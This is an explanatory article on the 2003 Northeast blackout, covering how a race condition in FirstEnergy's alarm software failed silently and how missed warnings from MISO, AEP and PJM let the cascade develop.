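# The 2003 Northeast Blackout and Cascades Hidden by Failed Alarm Systems

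## How a control room watches a power grid

On Thursday 14 August 2003, a few minutes after 16:00 local time, a power failure that had begun in northern Ohio spread across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada. It hit parts of eight states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Almost two hours before the collapse, shortly after 14:14, the alarm software had stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio. The operators carried on without knowing that it had failed.

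Operators have to watch a grid constantly because electricity is hard to store and hard to direct. In 2003 nobody could store it economically in large quantities, so generators had to produce it at the instant customers used it. Operators mainly adjust the output of the generators. They could not send alternating current down a chosen line without devices that were then too expensive for general use. Current takes every available path from generators to customers and divides among the paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is the opposition a path offers to alternating current. If two lines join the same two points and one has twice the impedance of the other, it carries a third of the power and the other carries two thirds. If either line is removed, the remaining line immediately and automatically carries all the power.

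### From the substation to the operator's desk

If the voltage falls on a 345,000-volt line near Akron, a device called a remote terminal unit records the change in the substation at the end of the line. It also records the power flowing on the line and the position of each circuit breaker, the switch that connects the line to the grid or cuts it off. A master station collects these readings over telephone lines or microwave radio, in a cycle that takes from a few seconds to several minutes. Together, this equipment forms a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. An operator can also use the system to send the remote terminal unit a command to open or close a breaker many miles away.

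The readings then pass into the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that displays the state of the grid, raises alarms and helps operators run the grid. The EMS updates the voltage on whichever screen shows that substation. An operator with that screen open may notice the change. Other operators rely on the alarm processor, the part of the EMS that checks incoming data for changes and exceeded limits. When the voltage drops below its limit, it sounds a tone at the operator's desk, changes a colour or symbol on the display and adds an entry to a log.

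A limit alarm signals that a quantity, such as voltage or power flow, has moved outside a range engineers set in advance, like the low-fuel light in a car. A status alarm signals the state of a device, such as a breaker that has opened or is open when it should be closed, and is more like a car's open-door light. A line can fail while every measurement on it looks normal. The first major FirstEnergy line to fail that afternoon was carrying 44 percent of its rated load, so no overload alarm on that line could have come first, and only a status alarm would have signaled the loss.

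Even a working limit alarm can miss a problem if its limit is poorly chosen. FirstEnergy accepted voltages down to 90 percent of the nominal value. Investigators for the Task Force later concluded that 95 percent was the appropriate minimum for the 345,000-volt system around Cleveland and Akron. An alarm set at 90 percent would not go off when the voltage was between those two levels.

Even attentive operators would be unlikely to manage a power grid without alarms, because there is too much to watch. FirstEnergy's grid was part of the Eastern Interconnection, the connected network that covers roughly the eastern two thirds of the United States and Canada. The computer model that the industry then used to calculate flows across this network contained more than 40,000 substation buses (the junctions where lines meet), 55,000 lines and transformers, and 6,000 generators. One control room watches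 only a fraction of the network, but that still means thousands of values, many of which change every few seconds. The Task Force judged it humanly impossible to follow so many events and conditions at once. Operators with working displays but no alarms would have to page through screen after screen repeatedly, and would still have trouble finding the one that mattered. In ordinary work, they therefore let alarms direct their attention and assume that nothing important has changed when no alarm sounds.

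A system's detection layer is the instruments, software and people that turn a change in the system into a warning someone can act on. For a control room, it includes everything from the remote terminal unit to the operator who hears the alarm tone, and a break anywhere along the way can stop the warning. If every screen goes black, the operators know they can't see the grid and can telephone the substations. In a silent failure, the detection layer fails without giving its users any sign, so they take the absence of warnings to mean the grid is safe, as they sensibly would when the layer is working.

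### Estimating the present and testing the next loss

An alarm covers one reading at one moment. Operators also need to know what is happening where instruments are missing or wrong, and what would happen if another part of the grid failed.

The state estimator fills gaps in the measurements. If three lines meet at a substation with no generator or customers of its own, and 300 megawatts arrive on the first line while 180 leave on the second, the third must be carrying away about 120, even if its meter is dead. A state estimator does this for the whole network at once. It combines the available measurements with a mathematical model of how the lines connect, and searches for voltages and flows that fit both. The remaining disagreement is called the mismatch, and if it is large, engineers know not to trust the solution. If a line has failed but the model still counts it as in service, the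 software cannot reconcile the measured and modelled flows, and returns either a poor solution or none.

Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state of the grid. The software simulates the loss of one line or generator, recalculates the flows, records every overload and every voltage that would fall too low, and then does the same for the next element on its list. This checks N-1 security, which means that the grid can lose any one of its N elements without exceeding emergency limits. Emergency limits are often somewhat higher than normal ones. For example, an operator might let a conductor reach 90°C in routine use and 100°C for a short specified period.

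A grid can fail this test while every line is within its limits. Suppose three identical lines share 240 megawatts, 80 each, and each has an emergency limit of 100. If one fails, the other two must carry 120 each, so the grid is insecure even before the failure, when no limit alarm sounds. FirstEnergy was in this position after it lost its first major line at 15:05. In the Task Force's modelling, the remaining high-voltage lines were all within their normal ratings, but the loss of one particular line would have pushed another past its emergency limit.

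In 2003, the rules for grid operators came from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary industry body founded in 1968 after an earlier north-eastern blackout. NERC set standards but had no power to enforce them. After any loss of equipment, operators had to identify the new worst case and adjust the grid as soon as practical, within 30 minutes at most, so that it could again survive the next single failure. The time limit is based on the judgement that a second independent failure within half an hour is unlikely. It offers much less protection when failures share a cause or when the first makes the second more likely.

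The deadline also assumed that operators knew a loss had occurred and could work out its consequences. Not every control room had a state estimator, and many did not use contingency analysis in real time. FirstEnergy had both. Its estimator ran every 30 minutes, but the automatic contingency analysis had caused problems since it was installed in 1995, so staff were supposed to run it by hand whenever they were unsure of the state of the grid. But operators who have heard no alarm have little reason to run it. More recent practice is called real-time assessment, which T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments* describes as using live data to evaluate existing and potential operating conditions.

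### How one lost line leads to the next

When relays (automatic protective devices) detect a short circuit on a line, they trip the line by opening its breakers. Often the breakers automatically reclose a moment later, in case the fault has cleared. If the fault persists, they open again and stay open, and the line is said to be locked out. The power it carried shifts immediately to the remaining lines.

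Those lines heat up, and the heat grows with the square of the current, so a line that picks up 20 percent more current produces 44 percent more heat. As the conductor heats, it expands and hangs lower between its towers. Weather also affects its temperature, which on a summer day can go from 60°C on a morning with average wind to 100°C in hot, nearly still air. FirstEnergy had assumed a wind of 1.9 metres per second when it calculated many of its emergency ratings, but after 15:00 that day the wind at some places near Akron was between zero and 0.6 metres per second. If a tree stands close enough beneath the line, current can arc to it without direct contact, and the relays disconnect that line as well.

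The Task Force concluded that three of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines in Ohio failed because trees had grown into space that should have been clear. All three were within their emergency ratings when they tripped. Sag may have contributed, but the lines should have stayed in service if the trees had been properly cut.

Voltage falls at the same time. Besides the power that does useful work, alternating-current equipment needs reactive power, which builds up the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Heavily loaded lines consume a lot of reactive power and cannot carry it far, so a region that loses lines or local generators can run short, and its voltage drops. Power is roughly voltage multiplied by current, so equipment that needs a fixed amount of power then draws more current. At 95 percent of normal voltage, it draws about 5 percent more current, which produces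 about 11 percent more heat in the line.

A cascade is a series of failures in which each loss puts more load on what remains and causes the next. The Task Force uses the word more narrowly, for the fast final stage that people cannot stop. In that stage the relays spread the damage. They detect a short circuit by its high current and low voltage. A badly overloaded grid produces the same combination on lines that have no fault, so the relays disconnect those too. On 14 August this stage took about seven minutes and shut down more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. The losses in Ohio that led up to it came minutes apart, slow enough for people to intervene.

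Operators first try to relieve an overloaded line by shifting output from one generator to another or curtailing power sales that burden the line, but curtailments usually took 30 to 60 minutes to have any effect. If these measures fail, operators can shed load, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid. With less demand inside the overloaded area, the surviving lines have less power to bring in, so they cool and the voltage recovers. Load shedding works much faster where the equipment exists. Some utilities had relays that shed load automatically when voltage fell too far. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme and could disconnect only a few blocks of customers by remote command.

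Whether operators can act in time depends on the response window and the detection delay. The response window runs from the first event that calls for action to the last moment at which an available action can still prevent the disaster. The detection delay runs from that same event until someone able to act knows of it. The window minus the delay is the time left for deciding and acting. If a line fails at 15:00 and load shedding can prevent a collapse until 16:00, an alarm within seconds leaves nearly the full hour, while a telephone call at 15:45 leaves 15 minutes. The window depends on which actions are available. A utility that can shed load with one command has a longer window than one that must first send crews to the switches, even if their grids are in identical condition.

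### Who was watching northern Ohio

The operator of each control area was primarily responsible for its reliability. A control area is a territory in which one organisation balances generation and demand from minute to minute, and North America had about 140 of them. FirstEnergy ran the one in northern Ohio, which combined four of FirstEnergy's seven utility companies and included Cleveland and Akron. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the one just to the south. The two grids were connected, and at least one of the lines that failed crossed the boundary, with each company owning the part on its own side.

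Eighteen reliability coordinators oversaw the control areas. Each monitored several utilities' grids together and coordinated their response in an emergency. FirstEnergy's coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which covered 37 control areas across more than a million square miles, from Manitoba to Kentucky. AEP's was PJM Interconnection, whose core territory was the mid-Atlantic states. A problem on a line between FirstEnergy and AEP therefore involved four control rooms, those of the two utilities and their two coordinators.

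MISO also had less authority over its members than the other coordinator, PJM. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. The Task Force found that MISO therefore lacked the authority that NERC's policy called for, but that it should have issued instructions to FirstEnergy anyway. FirstEnergy's EMS automatically sent its measurements to computers at MISO, AEP and PJM, and kept sending them after FirstEnergy's own alarms had stopped.

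## How FirstEnergy's alarms stopped without anyone noticing

FirstEnergy's EMS was a General Electric (GE) product called XA/21. The utility had used it since 1995 and last gave it a major update in 1998. By August 2003 GE offered a newer release, but FirstEnergy had not installed it because it planned to switch to another company's system. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, XA/21 contained about four million lines of code, and about a million of them made up the alarm processor.

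The last valid alarm reached the operators at 14:14. Soon afterwards the alarm processor got stuck processing a single event. After that, no alarm sounded a tone, appeared on a screen or printed in the log.

### A collision inside the alarm processor

A control-room computer runs many processes (programs or parts of programs) at the same time, and some of them share data. Suppose a shared counter shows that seven alarms are waiting. Process A finishes with one alarm, reads the 7 and calculates a new total of 6. Before A writes the 6, process B finishes with another alarm, also reads 7 and calculates 6. Both write 6, although only five alarms are left. A routine set to handle six alarms will then process those five and search forever for a sixth. If B had read the counter a moment later, after A had written 6, it would have written the correct total of 5.

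Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process runs first. They usually prevent it with a lock, which makes B wait until A has finished.

XA/21 had a race condition. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that a coding error in one process allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at once. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. The error occurred only if both processes accessed the data within milliseconds of each other, so it could go unnoticed for years.

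FirstEnergy's spokesman, Ralph DiNicola, described the fault differently in CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, a 2004 Associated Press story. He said that systems trying to reach the same information got the equivalent of busy signals, which would mean that neither process got access, whereas Unum said that both did. Unum's version is probably more reliable, since GE wrote the software and later reproduced the fault.

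When a program crashes, it disappears from the computer's list of running processes, and monitoring software can detect that. A program in an infinite loop stays on the list and keeps using the CPU, so FirstEnergy's alarm processor was still listed as running all afternoon.

### How one stuck program brought down two servers

Measurements kept arriving from the substations after the alarm processor got stuck. The data it had not checked filled and eventually overflowed its input buffers, the memory that holds data until a program is ready for it.

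Between 14:20 and 14:25, some of the EMS terminals at remote substations stopped working. FirstEnergy later concluded that data queued for the terminals had overloaded their buffers too. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force never found out why some terminals failed while others kept working. The data links to the remote sites were also down, so a technician who saw a dead terminal could reasonably have suspected a communications fault.

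At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm processor failed. The stuck program, the queue of data for the remote terminals, or both may have brought it down. XA/21 ran on several servers, and FirstEnergy kept one of them on standby to take over if another failed. This automatic transfer, called failover, works well when hardware breaks, because the programs still work and can run on another machine. But on 14 August the alarm processor itself was stuck, and failover moved it to the standby server in that state, along with everything else that had been running on the first server. The standby server failed as well at 14:54.

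FirstEnergy's backup server protected against a hardware failure but not against a fault in the software that both servers ran. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

With both servers down, the EMS also lost automatic generation control, the function that adjusts power plants to match demand. The Task Force found no sign that this contributed to the blackout. FirstEnergy switched to a backup controller at 15:00 and used it until the first server came back a few minutes later.

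### Why the signs misled people

For about an hour and a half, the operators received no alarms. On a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time, according to NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). If "scores" means 40, an alarm normally came every two and a quarter minutes. If alarms arrived independently, the chance of a 15-minute gap would be about 1 in 800. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than that. Still, the lack of alarms was already odd by 14:30, especially on an afternoon when voltages were falling.

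Busy operators can easily miss the absence of alarms. Engineers can set up an EMS to raise an alarm when its own alarm function fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such feature. NERC found that it also lacked any periodic check on the alarm processor. Even a simple heartbeat, a regular signal that stops when its sender stops, could have exposed the problem within minutes, provided that the stuck program itself sent it.

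When a terminal or server failed, the EMS automatically paged FirstEnergy's information technology (IT) staff, but not the operators. The IT staff began working on the servers without telling the operators, and had no formal procedure for notifying them.

The pages sent to the IT staff mentioned servers and terminals but not alarms. When the second server failed at 14:54, the IT staff knew that they had lost the functions it hosted, but not that the alarm processor had stopped 40 minutes earlier. NERC therefore concluded that better communication could not have revealed the alarm failure during those 40 minutes. The IT staff could still have warned the operators at 14:54, 11 minutes before the first major line failed at 15:05.

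How much the IT staff understood is less clear. The Task Force wrote that they would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. FirstEnergy told investigators that the staff did not know the alarms had failed until 15:42. Both could be true if the staff understood the connection but thought restarting the first server had fixed the problem.

FirstEnergy's IT staff finished restarting the server at 15:08. The start-up diagnostics showed that the server and all the expected processes were running, and generation control came back. The alarm processor was among the running processes, but it was still frozen. The diagnostics had checked that the program was running, but not whether it could produce an alarm. The IT staff could have found out by triggering a test alarm or asking an operator whether any alarms had come in. NERC concluded that full testing would have revealed the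 failure as early as 15:08.

The restart may even have made things worse by removing some of the visible symptoms. While both servers were down, the operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, took as long as 59 seconds to refresh. Operators often had to go through several layers of screens to find information, so even a simple check could take minutes. But FirstEnergy discovered the slowdown in tests after the blackout. There is no record that an operator complained about it at the time, and the problem would have eased once the first server was back.

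The paper charts on the control-room wall were misleading in a different way. Pens driven by the EMS traced the total load on FirstEnergy's system and the flow on two important lines. When the servers failed, the paper kept moving and the pens stayed at the last valid reading, drawing flat lines. The load on a grid is never perfectly constant, so anyone who studied the charts could have seen that they were wrong, but at a glance a flat line looks like a calm system. If the pens had stopped drawing or dropped to zero, the failure would have been much harder to overlook.

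The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the charts. That finding is a little less certain because the report's endnotes mention a recorded conversation at 15:01 in which two men, Phil and Tom, talked about "flatlining". Someone had switched generation control to the backup a minute earlier, so at least one person probably knew that part of the computer system had stopped. The investigators could not establish how that person found out, or whether anyone discussed what else might have failed.

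The control room received several smaller clues by telephone. Callers reported three failed remote consoles at 14:19 and again at 14:25. At 14:32 scheduling staff said the totals had not updated after they entered changes. At 14:36 a technician who had come in early for the 15:00 shift reported that the terminal at his site was dead. The Task Force says the operators first learned about the terminals at 14:36, but its list of calls shows that they had heard about them earlier. Each problem looked minor and local, and different people heard about different ones.

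Most of the EMS also kept working. It collected largely valid measurements from the substations, and operators could still use it to control equipment. At 14:27 a line that FirstEnergy shared with AEP tripped and reclosed. AEP's control room got an alarm, but FirstEnergy's did not. A FirstEnergy operator who opened the right display after a line failed could have seen that the line's breakers were open, but without an alarm he had no particular reason to open it. When outsiders called about tripped lines, the operators checked their alarm log, found no alarms, and believed the log over the callers.

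FirstEnergy's operators could still get correct information for most of what they looked up, but the system no longer alerted them to problems they needed to check. Blank screens would probably have been safer, because the operators would have noticed the failure.

### What happened at 15:42

At 15:41 the lights flickered in FirstEnergy's control building as it lost grid power and switched to emergency power. A minute later, the operator at the western transmission desk told the IT staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." He said callers had been reporting trips that did not appear in his event summary. His remark, 88 minutes after the last alarm, is the earliest evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the problem. Three major lines had already failed. He worked it out by comparing the callers' reports with his screen, and the page alerts, charts and slow screens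 seem to have played no part.

The official accounts do not fully agree about who told whom that the alarms had failed. In most places the Task Force says the operator informed the IT staff, and NERC agrees. In one passage, however, the Task Force says calls from the IT staff made the operators realise that their alarms had failed. The western desk operator's recorded words fit the first version better. Nothing suggests that he told the other operators straight away. The alarm failure first appears in the eastern desk's log at 15:45.

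The western desk's log has an entry that refers to the loss of alarms at 14:14. If the operator wrote it at that time, he knew about the failure almost an hour and a half before he told anyone, and the failure was not silent. The Task Force could not determine when he wrote the entry. NERC judged that he added it later and used the time of the last known alarm.

NERC is very likely right that the 14:14 log entry was written afterward. An operator would have had no reason to suspect a failure until several minutes had passed without an alarm, so an entry made on noticing it should have shown a later time. Someone who looked back through the log to see when the alarms had stopped would have written 14:14. Investigators also found no evidence in recordings, interviews or other log entries that anyone discussed the failure before 15:42.

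Once the IT staff knew the alarms had failed, they discussed a cold reboot with the operators. A warm reboot, like the one at 15:08, restarts a single machine. A cold reboot shuts down and restarts every computer and console in the EMS, which takes much longer. The operators thought the grid was in a precarious state. They understood that they would have even fewer tools until the system came back, and they did not know how long that would take. They and the IT staff decided against the cold reboot.

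The decision not to do a cold reboot was reasonable given what FirstEnergy's staff knew. The operators had finally learned that they could not rely on their alarms, and a cold reboot would also have taken down the displays they still had for checking the grid by hand. FirstEnergy and GE did not work out that a cold reboot would fix the alarms until a support call late that evening. Staff did one early the next morning, and the alarms came back.

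Between 15:46 and 15:59, the IT staff instead tried to fix the alarms with warm reboots of both servers, which caused some of the same problems. Generation control stopped again, and the screens probably slowed down as they had before. The operators lost part of their view of the grid for 13 minutes while more lines were failing, and the alarms stayed frozen.

FirstEnergy had lost its alarms before. One employee who had worked as an operator told investigators that alarms often updated slowly or stopped working completely, and that he was not surprised they had failed on 14 August. Another said that both servers had been down at the same time before, and that the main problem then was that no new alarms came in. According to the company, the alarm processor had never locked up in this way, and the IT staff did not recognise the fault or know how to correct it.

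The IT staff did not need to recognise the problem to warn the operators. If an earlier double server failure had stopped the alarms, another one at 14:54 was a good reason to call the control room and ask whether they were working. The history also makes it harder to excuse FirstEnergy for having no way to detect an alarm failure. The company knew from experience that its alarms sometimes stopped, even if it could not have predicted a race condition in a million lines of GE's code.

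### How GE reproduced the fault

About half a dozen GE employees worked with FirstEnergy and consultants from Kema to find out what had happened. At first they could not rule out Blaster, a computer worm that had begun spreading three days before the blackout. Blaster could not have infected XA/21, which did not run on Windows. The Task Force later found no evidence that any worm or attacker had contributed to the blackout.

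The team read the alarm processor's code and tried to recreate the failure in GE's laboratory in Florida. Feeding alarms into the program at normal speed was not enough, so they had to insert delays into the code while the alarms were coming in.

The delays worked because they gave the processes more time to collide. Suppose one process needs a millisecond to update shared data, and another accesses the same data once every second. The chance that the access happens during any given update is about 1 in 1,000. If an engineer adds a half-second pause during the update, the chance rises to about 1 in 2. A fault that might otherwise take years to appear can then show up within seconds.

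The search took about eight weeks according to The Register, but CRN reported that the company had identified the fault by late October, which would be closer to ten or eleven weeks. GE then sent a patch to its other XA/21 customers. The laboratory work showed that the bug could freeze the alarm processor in an infinite loop. It could not prove that the same collision happened in Ohio at 14:14, but the symptoms match closely and this is by far the best explanation available.

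The trigger for the collision that afternoon is less certain. Joseph Bucciero, a senior vice president at Kema, told the Associated Press that the bug had surfaced because so many unusual events were happening at once, and that three FirstEnergy lines had already short-circuited by then. He cannot be right about the lines, because the alarms stopped shortly after 14:14 and the first of the three did not fail for good until 15:05. Even the brief trip on the line shared with AEP came 13 minutes after the last alarm.

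FirstEnergy had lost a large generating unit, Eastlake 5, at 13:31, and voltages were falling before 14:14. Those conditions may have produced an unusual number of alarms. The Register also blamed a rare combination of events and alarm conditions but did not identify them.

### Three million hours without this failure

GE argued that it could hardly have found the bug in advance. Unum said the company had tested the software exhaustively, and that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. GE had more than 100 customers for the system, and three million hours is about three and a half years of continuous operation at each of 100 utilities.

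Three million hours sounds like overwhelming evidence of reliability, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose the fault strikes at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour. The probability of getting through *T* hours without a failure is then

e^(−*rT*)

To set an upper bound on the failure rate, statisticians often find the rate at which a record with no failures would have only a 5 percent chance. That happens when *rT* is about 3, so with *T* at three million hours, the 95 percent upper bound on *r* is about one failure per million hours. The true rate could be far lower.

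At the upper bound of one failure per million hours, a single utility would have a failure about once in 114 years. But 100 installations running around the clock add up to 876,000 hours a year, so GE's record could not rule out a fault that froze the alarms at one of them almost every year. If the Ohio failure is counted as one event in slightly over three million hours, the simplest estimate is one failure among the 100 installations every three and a half years, although a single event is very weak evidence for any rate.

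The bug may also have caused more failures than GE believed, because a frozen alarm processor gives no sign that it has frozen. If one froze at another utility on a quiet night and someone restarted the whole system for an unrelated reason, the alarms would have come back and nobody would have had anything to report. FirstEnergy's own staff were used to alarms failing from time to time. There is no evidence that this bug caused any of those earlier failures, but GE could count only the failures that someone noticed and diagnosed.

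A bigger problem is the assumption that the risk is the same every hour. A collision can happen only when two processes use the same data at nearly the same moment, and they use it more often when more alarms come in. If alarms arrive ten times as fast and both processes use the data ten times as often, collisions become roughly 100 times as frequent. The software is therefore most likely to fail during a burst of alarms, when operators need it most.

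Quiet hours provide little evidence about a fault like that. Suppose only one hour in 1,000 brings a serious burst of alarms, and the bug can strike only during those hours. Then only about 3,000 of GE's three million hours tested the software for it. The same calculation gives an upper bound of one failure per 1,000 hours of heavy alarms. Across 100 utilities, that is still at most nearly one failure a year, but every failure would happen while a control room was dealing with serious trouble.

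Experts disagreed about whether GE should have caught the bug. Unum doubted that more testing would have helped. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry group, agreed that testing will always miss some faults in such complex code. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, told The Register that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build reliable software. He compared the failure with the 1990 collapse of AT&T's telephone network, which also began with a small software flaw.

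Unum is probably right that more testing of the same kind would have achieved little, since millions of hours of ordinary use had not exposed the bug. But GE eventually reproduced it by inserting delays, and it could have used that method before selling the software, though with more difficulty, because the engineers would not have known which of a million lines to slow down. Neumann's criticism is more convincing when applied to design. Strict rules about which process may write to shared data can prevent this kind of collision without anyone having to find it in a test.

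Kropp also suggested being suspicious of a system that is behaving "abnormally well". FirstEnergy could have applied that advice without knowing anything about the code. A check that the alarm processor was producing some output every few minutes would have caught this bug and any other fault that stopped the alarms completely.

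## Why warnings from neighbouring control rooms did not get through

MISO, AEP and PJM were still receiving FirstEnergy's measurements, so they could have seen what its operators were missing, and all three eventually telephoned FirstEnergy. AEP made the first useful call at 14:32, 18 minutes after FirstEnergy's last alarm, but FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that they had lost a major line until about 15:45. MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, did not call about the failing lines until 15:36.

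### MISO's state estimator

MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and used the results for contingency analysis, though it considered both tools still under development. At about 12:15 the estimator returned a solution with a large mismatch. A line owned by the utility Cinergy had failed a few minutes earlier, but the model still showed it as in service because MISO had not yet set up an automatic link for that line's status. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good estimate by 13:00 and a good contingency analysis at 13:07.

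He had switched off the trigger that started the estimator every five minutes so that he could find the fault. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch, thinking everything was working again. MISO discovered the mistake at about 14:40, after 93 minutes and some 18 missed runs. Like the unrelated software fault at FirstEnergy, this failure gave no warning. The last results on file were good, and nobody had noticed that they were getting old.

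When MISO's staff switched the trigger back on, the estimator failed again. This time the likely cause was Stuart-Atlanta, a line in southern Ohio that had hit trees and locked out at 14:02. The line was in PJM's area, and its status did not feed automatically into MISO's model either. MISO checked an industry database of equipment outages and found no entry for the line. But as NERC pointed out, the line's operator had 24 hours to report an outage there, so the missing entry was almost no evidence that the line had stayed in service over the past hour or two.

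At 15:09 an engineer told MISO's operator that Stuart-Atlanta seemed to be the problem. The operator replied, wrongly, that the line was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to solve a model that included the disconnected line. Shortly after 15:30 the operator called PJM, which confirmed the outage. Once MISO corrected the line's status, the estimator produced a solution, and a manual contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41. Both tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began its fast final stage.

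The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that losing Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. The outage mattered only because it stalled MISO's state estimator. If the estimator had been running on schedule, it would have failed within minutes of 14:02, and the search for the cause could have started then. The actual search started at 14:40 and took 61 minutes. A search of the same length starting at 14:05 would have ended at about 15:06, just after FirstEnergy lost its first major line, instead of 36 minutes after. Even this timing is optimistic, because NERC found that MISO had not connected the real-time status of critical lines to its estimator, so FirstEnergy's loss might have stalled it again.

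Two ordinary line failures stalled MISO's estimator within two hours. A backup like that is most likely to be out of action on days when lines are failing, so it was not just bad luck that both control rooms were impaired on the same afternoon.

The Task Force report treats MISO's contingency analysis tool as effectively out of service at around 15:00, but it also cites an interview at MISO that conflicts with this. According to the interview, the tool showed several hundred violations at about that time, including some on FirstEnergy's grid, and MISO's operators discussed those with PJM. If the tool did produce such a list, it was probably working from a bad estimate of the grid's state, and the operators would have had trouble telling which warnings were real.

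### Breaker alarms that did not name a line

MISO also had alarms, and they were working. FirstEnergy's first major line to fail, Harding-Chamberlin, locked out at 15:05, and MISO's system registered the change as an alarm.

The alarm showed only that breakers had changed position. An operator had to look up which line they belonged to. Unless MISO specifically monitored that line, the operator then had to look up its flowgate, a line or group of lines that coordinators watch as a likely bottleneck. Clicking on the alarm did not bring up these details. MISO's operators missed the alarms, and MISO did not learn that the Harding-Chamberlin line had failed until it reviewed the breaker log that evening.

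Software called a topology processor can automatically determine from breaker positions which lines are in service. MISO had one but had not yet set it up to recognise line failures. MISO's detection therefore failed at a later step than FirstEnergy's. The measurement arrived and the alarm went off, but nobody worked out from it that a major line was out of service.

MISO's main tool for watching flowgates took its outage information from the database that utilities had a day to update. NERC calculated that with current information the tool would have shown, as early as 15:10, that losing a second line, Hanna-Juniper, would overload a third, Star-Juniper. The tool predicted no overload because its data still showed Harding-Chamberlin in service.

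Hanna-Juniper failed at 15:32. The overload that followed set off alarms at MISO, and at 15:36 its operator called FirstEnergy to warn about what would happen if Hanna-Juniper were lost. When the call began, he did not know that it had already been out for four minutes.

### What the callers told FirstEnergy

AEP's calls concerned Star-South Canton, the line it shared with FirstEnergy, which had tripped and reclosed at 14:27. AEP had seen the breakers operate at its own end. At 14:32 it asked what FirstEnergy had seen at the other end, and FirstEnergy's operator said he had seen nothing. AEP repeated the time of the trip and said that its breakers had reclosed successfully. At 14:51 FirstEnergy's staff discussed the call among themselves and were concerned that they had seen no sign of a trip, but they did not pursue the matter.

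AEP called again at 15:19 with better evidence. A technician at the South Canton substation had confirmed that the relays there had operated. FirstEnergy's operator again answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem.

The 14:27 trip was harder to check than the later failures. The line had reclosed, so a display of the breakers at 14:32 would have shown nothing wrong. The alarm log was the obvious place to look for a trip that was already over, but it had stopped 13 minutes before the trip. To find out whether the line had tripped, the operator would have had to ask somebody to inspect the relays at the Star end.

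At 15:20 AEP decided to treat its own relay and fault-recorder data as a "fluke" and to check the relay equipment for a defect. This was understandable, because relays do sometimes trip a healthy line, and a real fault on a shared line should normally leave evidence at both ends. AEP probably took FirstEnergy's answer as independent evidence that there had been no fault. But FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed and could not have reported one, so the answer led AEP to doubt equipment that was working properly.

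By the second call, Harding-Chamberlin had been out for 14 minutes, but AEP was still asking about an event 52 minutes old. In the calls the investigators describe, nobody reported the loss of Harding-Chamberlin before 15:35. An operator who believed AEP would have learned only that his alarms had missed a trip, but that should have been enough to make him check the breaker displays, where he could have found the open line.

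After Hanna-Juniper failed, calls came in quickly. At 15:35 an operator at the Mansfield power plant reported voltage spikes and an alarm on his generator. A dispatcher reported a "bump". FirstEnergy's control centre in Reading, Pennsylvania, said fault recorders had activated and asked whether something had happened near the Perry nuclear plant. Perry's operator then called about a spike on the main transformer and said, "I know something ain't right."

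FirstEnergy's operators now suspected trouble, but not on their own grid. One said at about 15:41 that it had to be in the local distribution network or "somebody else's problem", and added, "I'm not showing anything." The plant operators could not easily correct him, because a voltage spike at a generator shows that something has happened nearby, but not which line failed or who owns it.

Another report came from a tree-trimming crew working close to the Hanna-Juniper line, who had watched it hit a tree. When the report reached the control room at 15:45, it named a different line in the same area. The operator could see power flowing on that line, so the report looked like a mistake.

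AEP's third call, also at 15:45, convinced FirstEnergy's operator. The Star-South Canton line had locked out four minutes earlier, and this time the operator checked AEP's report against the actual breaker positions at Star and saw that the breakers were open. The western desk operator had told the IT staff about the computer trouble at 15:42, which may have made his colleagues more willing to believe outsiders. The check was also easier because breakers stay open after a line locks out.

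After trusting a failed alarm log for an hour and a half, the operators became too distrustful of their equipment. From 15:48 they sent staff to monitor substations in person because they did not think they could do so from the control room, even though they had displays that still worked.

FirstEnergy's staff did tell MISO about their computer trouble, at least in passing. In September 2003 a House of Representatives committee released 650 pages of MISO's telephone transcripts. The Associated Press (2003) quoted a FirstEnergy technician, Jerry Snickey, telling a MISO technician, Don Hunter, "We have no clue. Our computer is giving us fits, too." Hunter complained that he had called about ten minutes earlier and had expected an answer by then. CBS News also quoted Hunter as saying, "I can't get a big picture of what's going on."

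The Associated Press put Hunter's first call just after 15:43, but it was probably the 15:36 call. The Task Force matched a MISO recording stamped 14:43 to 15:36, which suggests that the recorder was set one hour behind Ohio time and ran seven minutes fast. If so, the exchange with Snickey took place at about 15:46, soon after FirstEnergy's staff recognised the alarm failure. In the published excerpts, Snickey complains about the computer but does not say the alarms have stopped. A clear request for help could have prompted MISO's staff to read through their breaker log.

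### What kept the clues apart inside FirstEnergy

The Task Force considered the lack of information sharing among FirstEnergy's operators the most critical reason they took so long to put the clues together. The reliability operator, who was responsible for voltage, sat across the hall from the transmission operators, who dealt with lines. At 13:22, before the alarms failed, he told a power plant, "We're sagging all over the system. I need some help." Falling voltage and reports of tripped lines are much more alarming together than separately, but different people knew about each.

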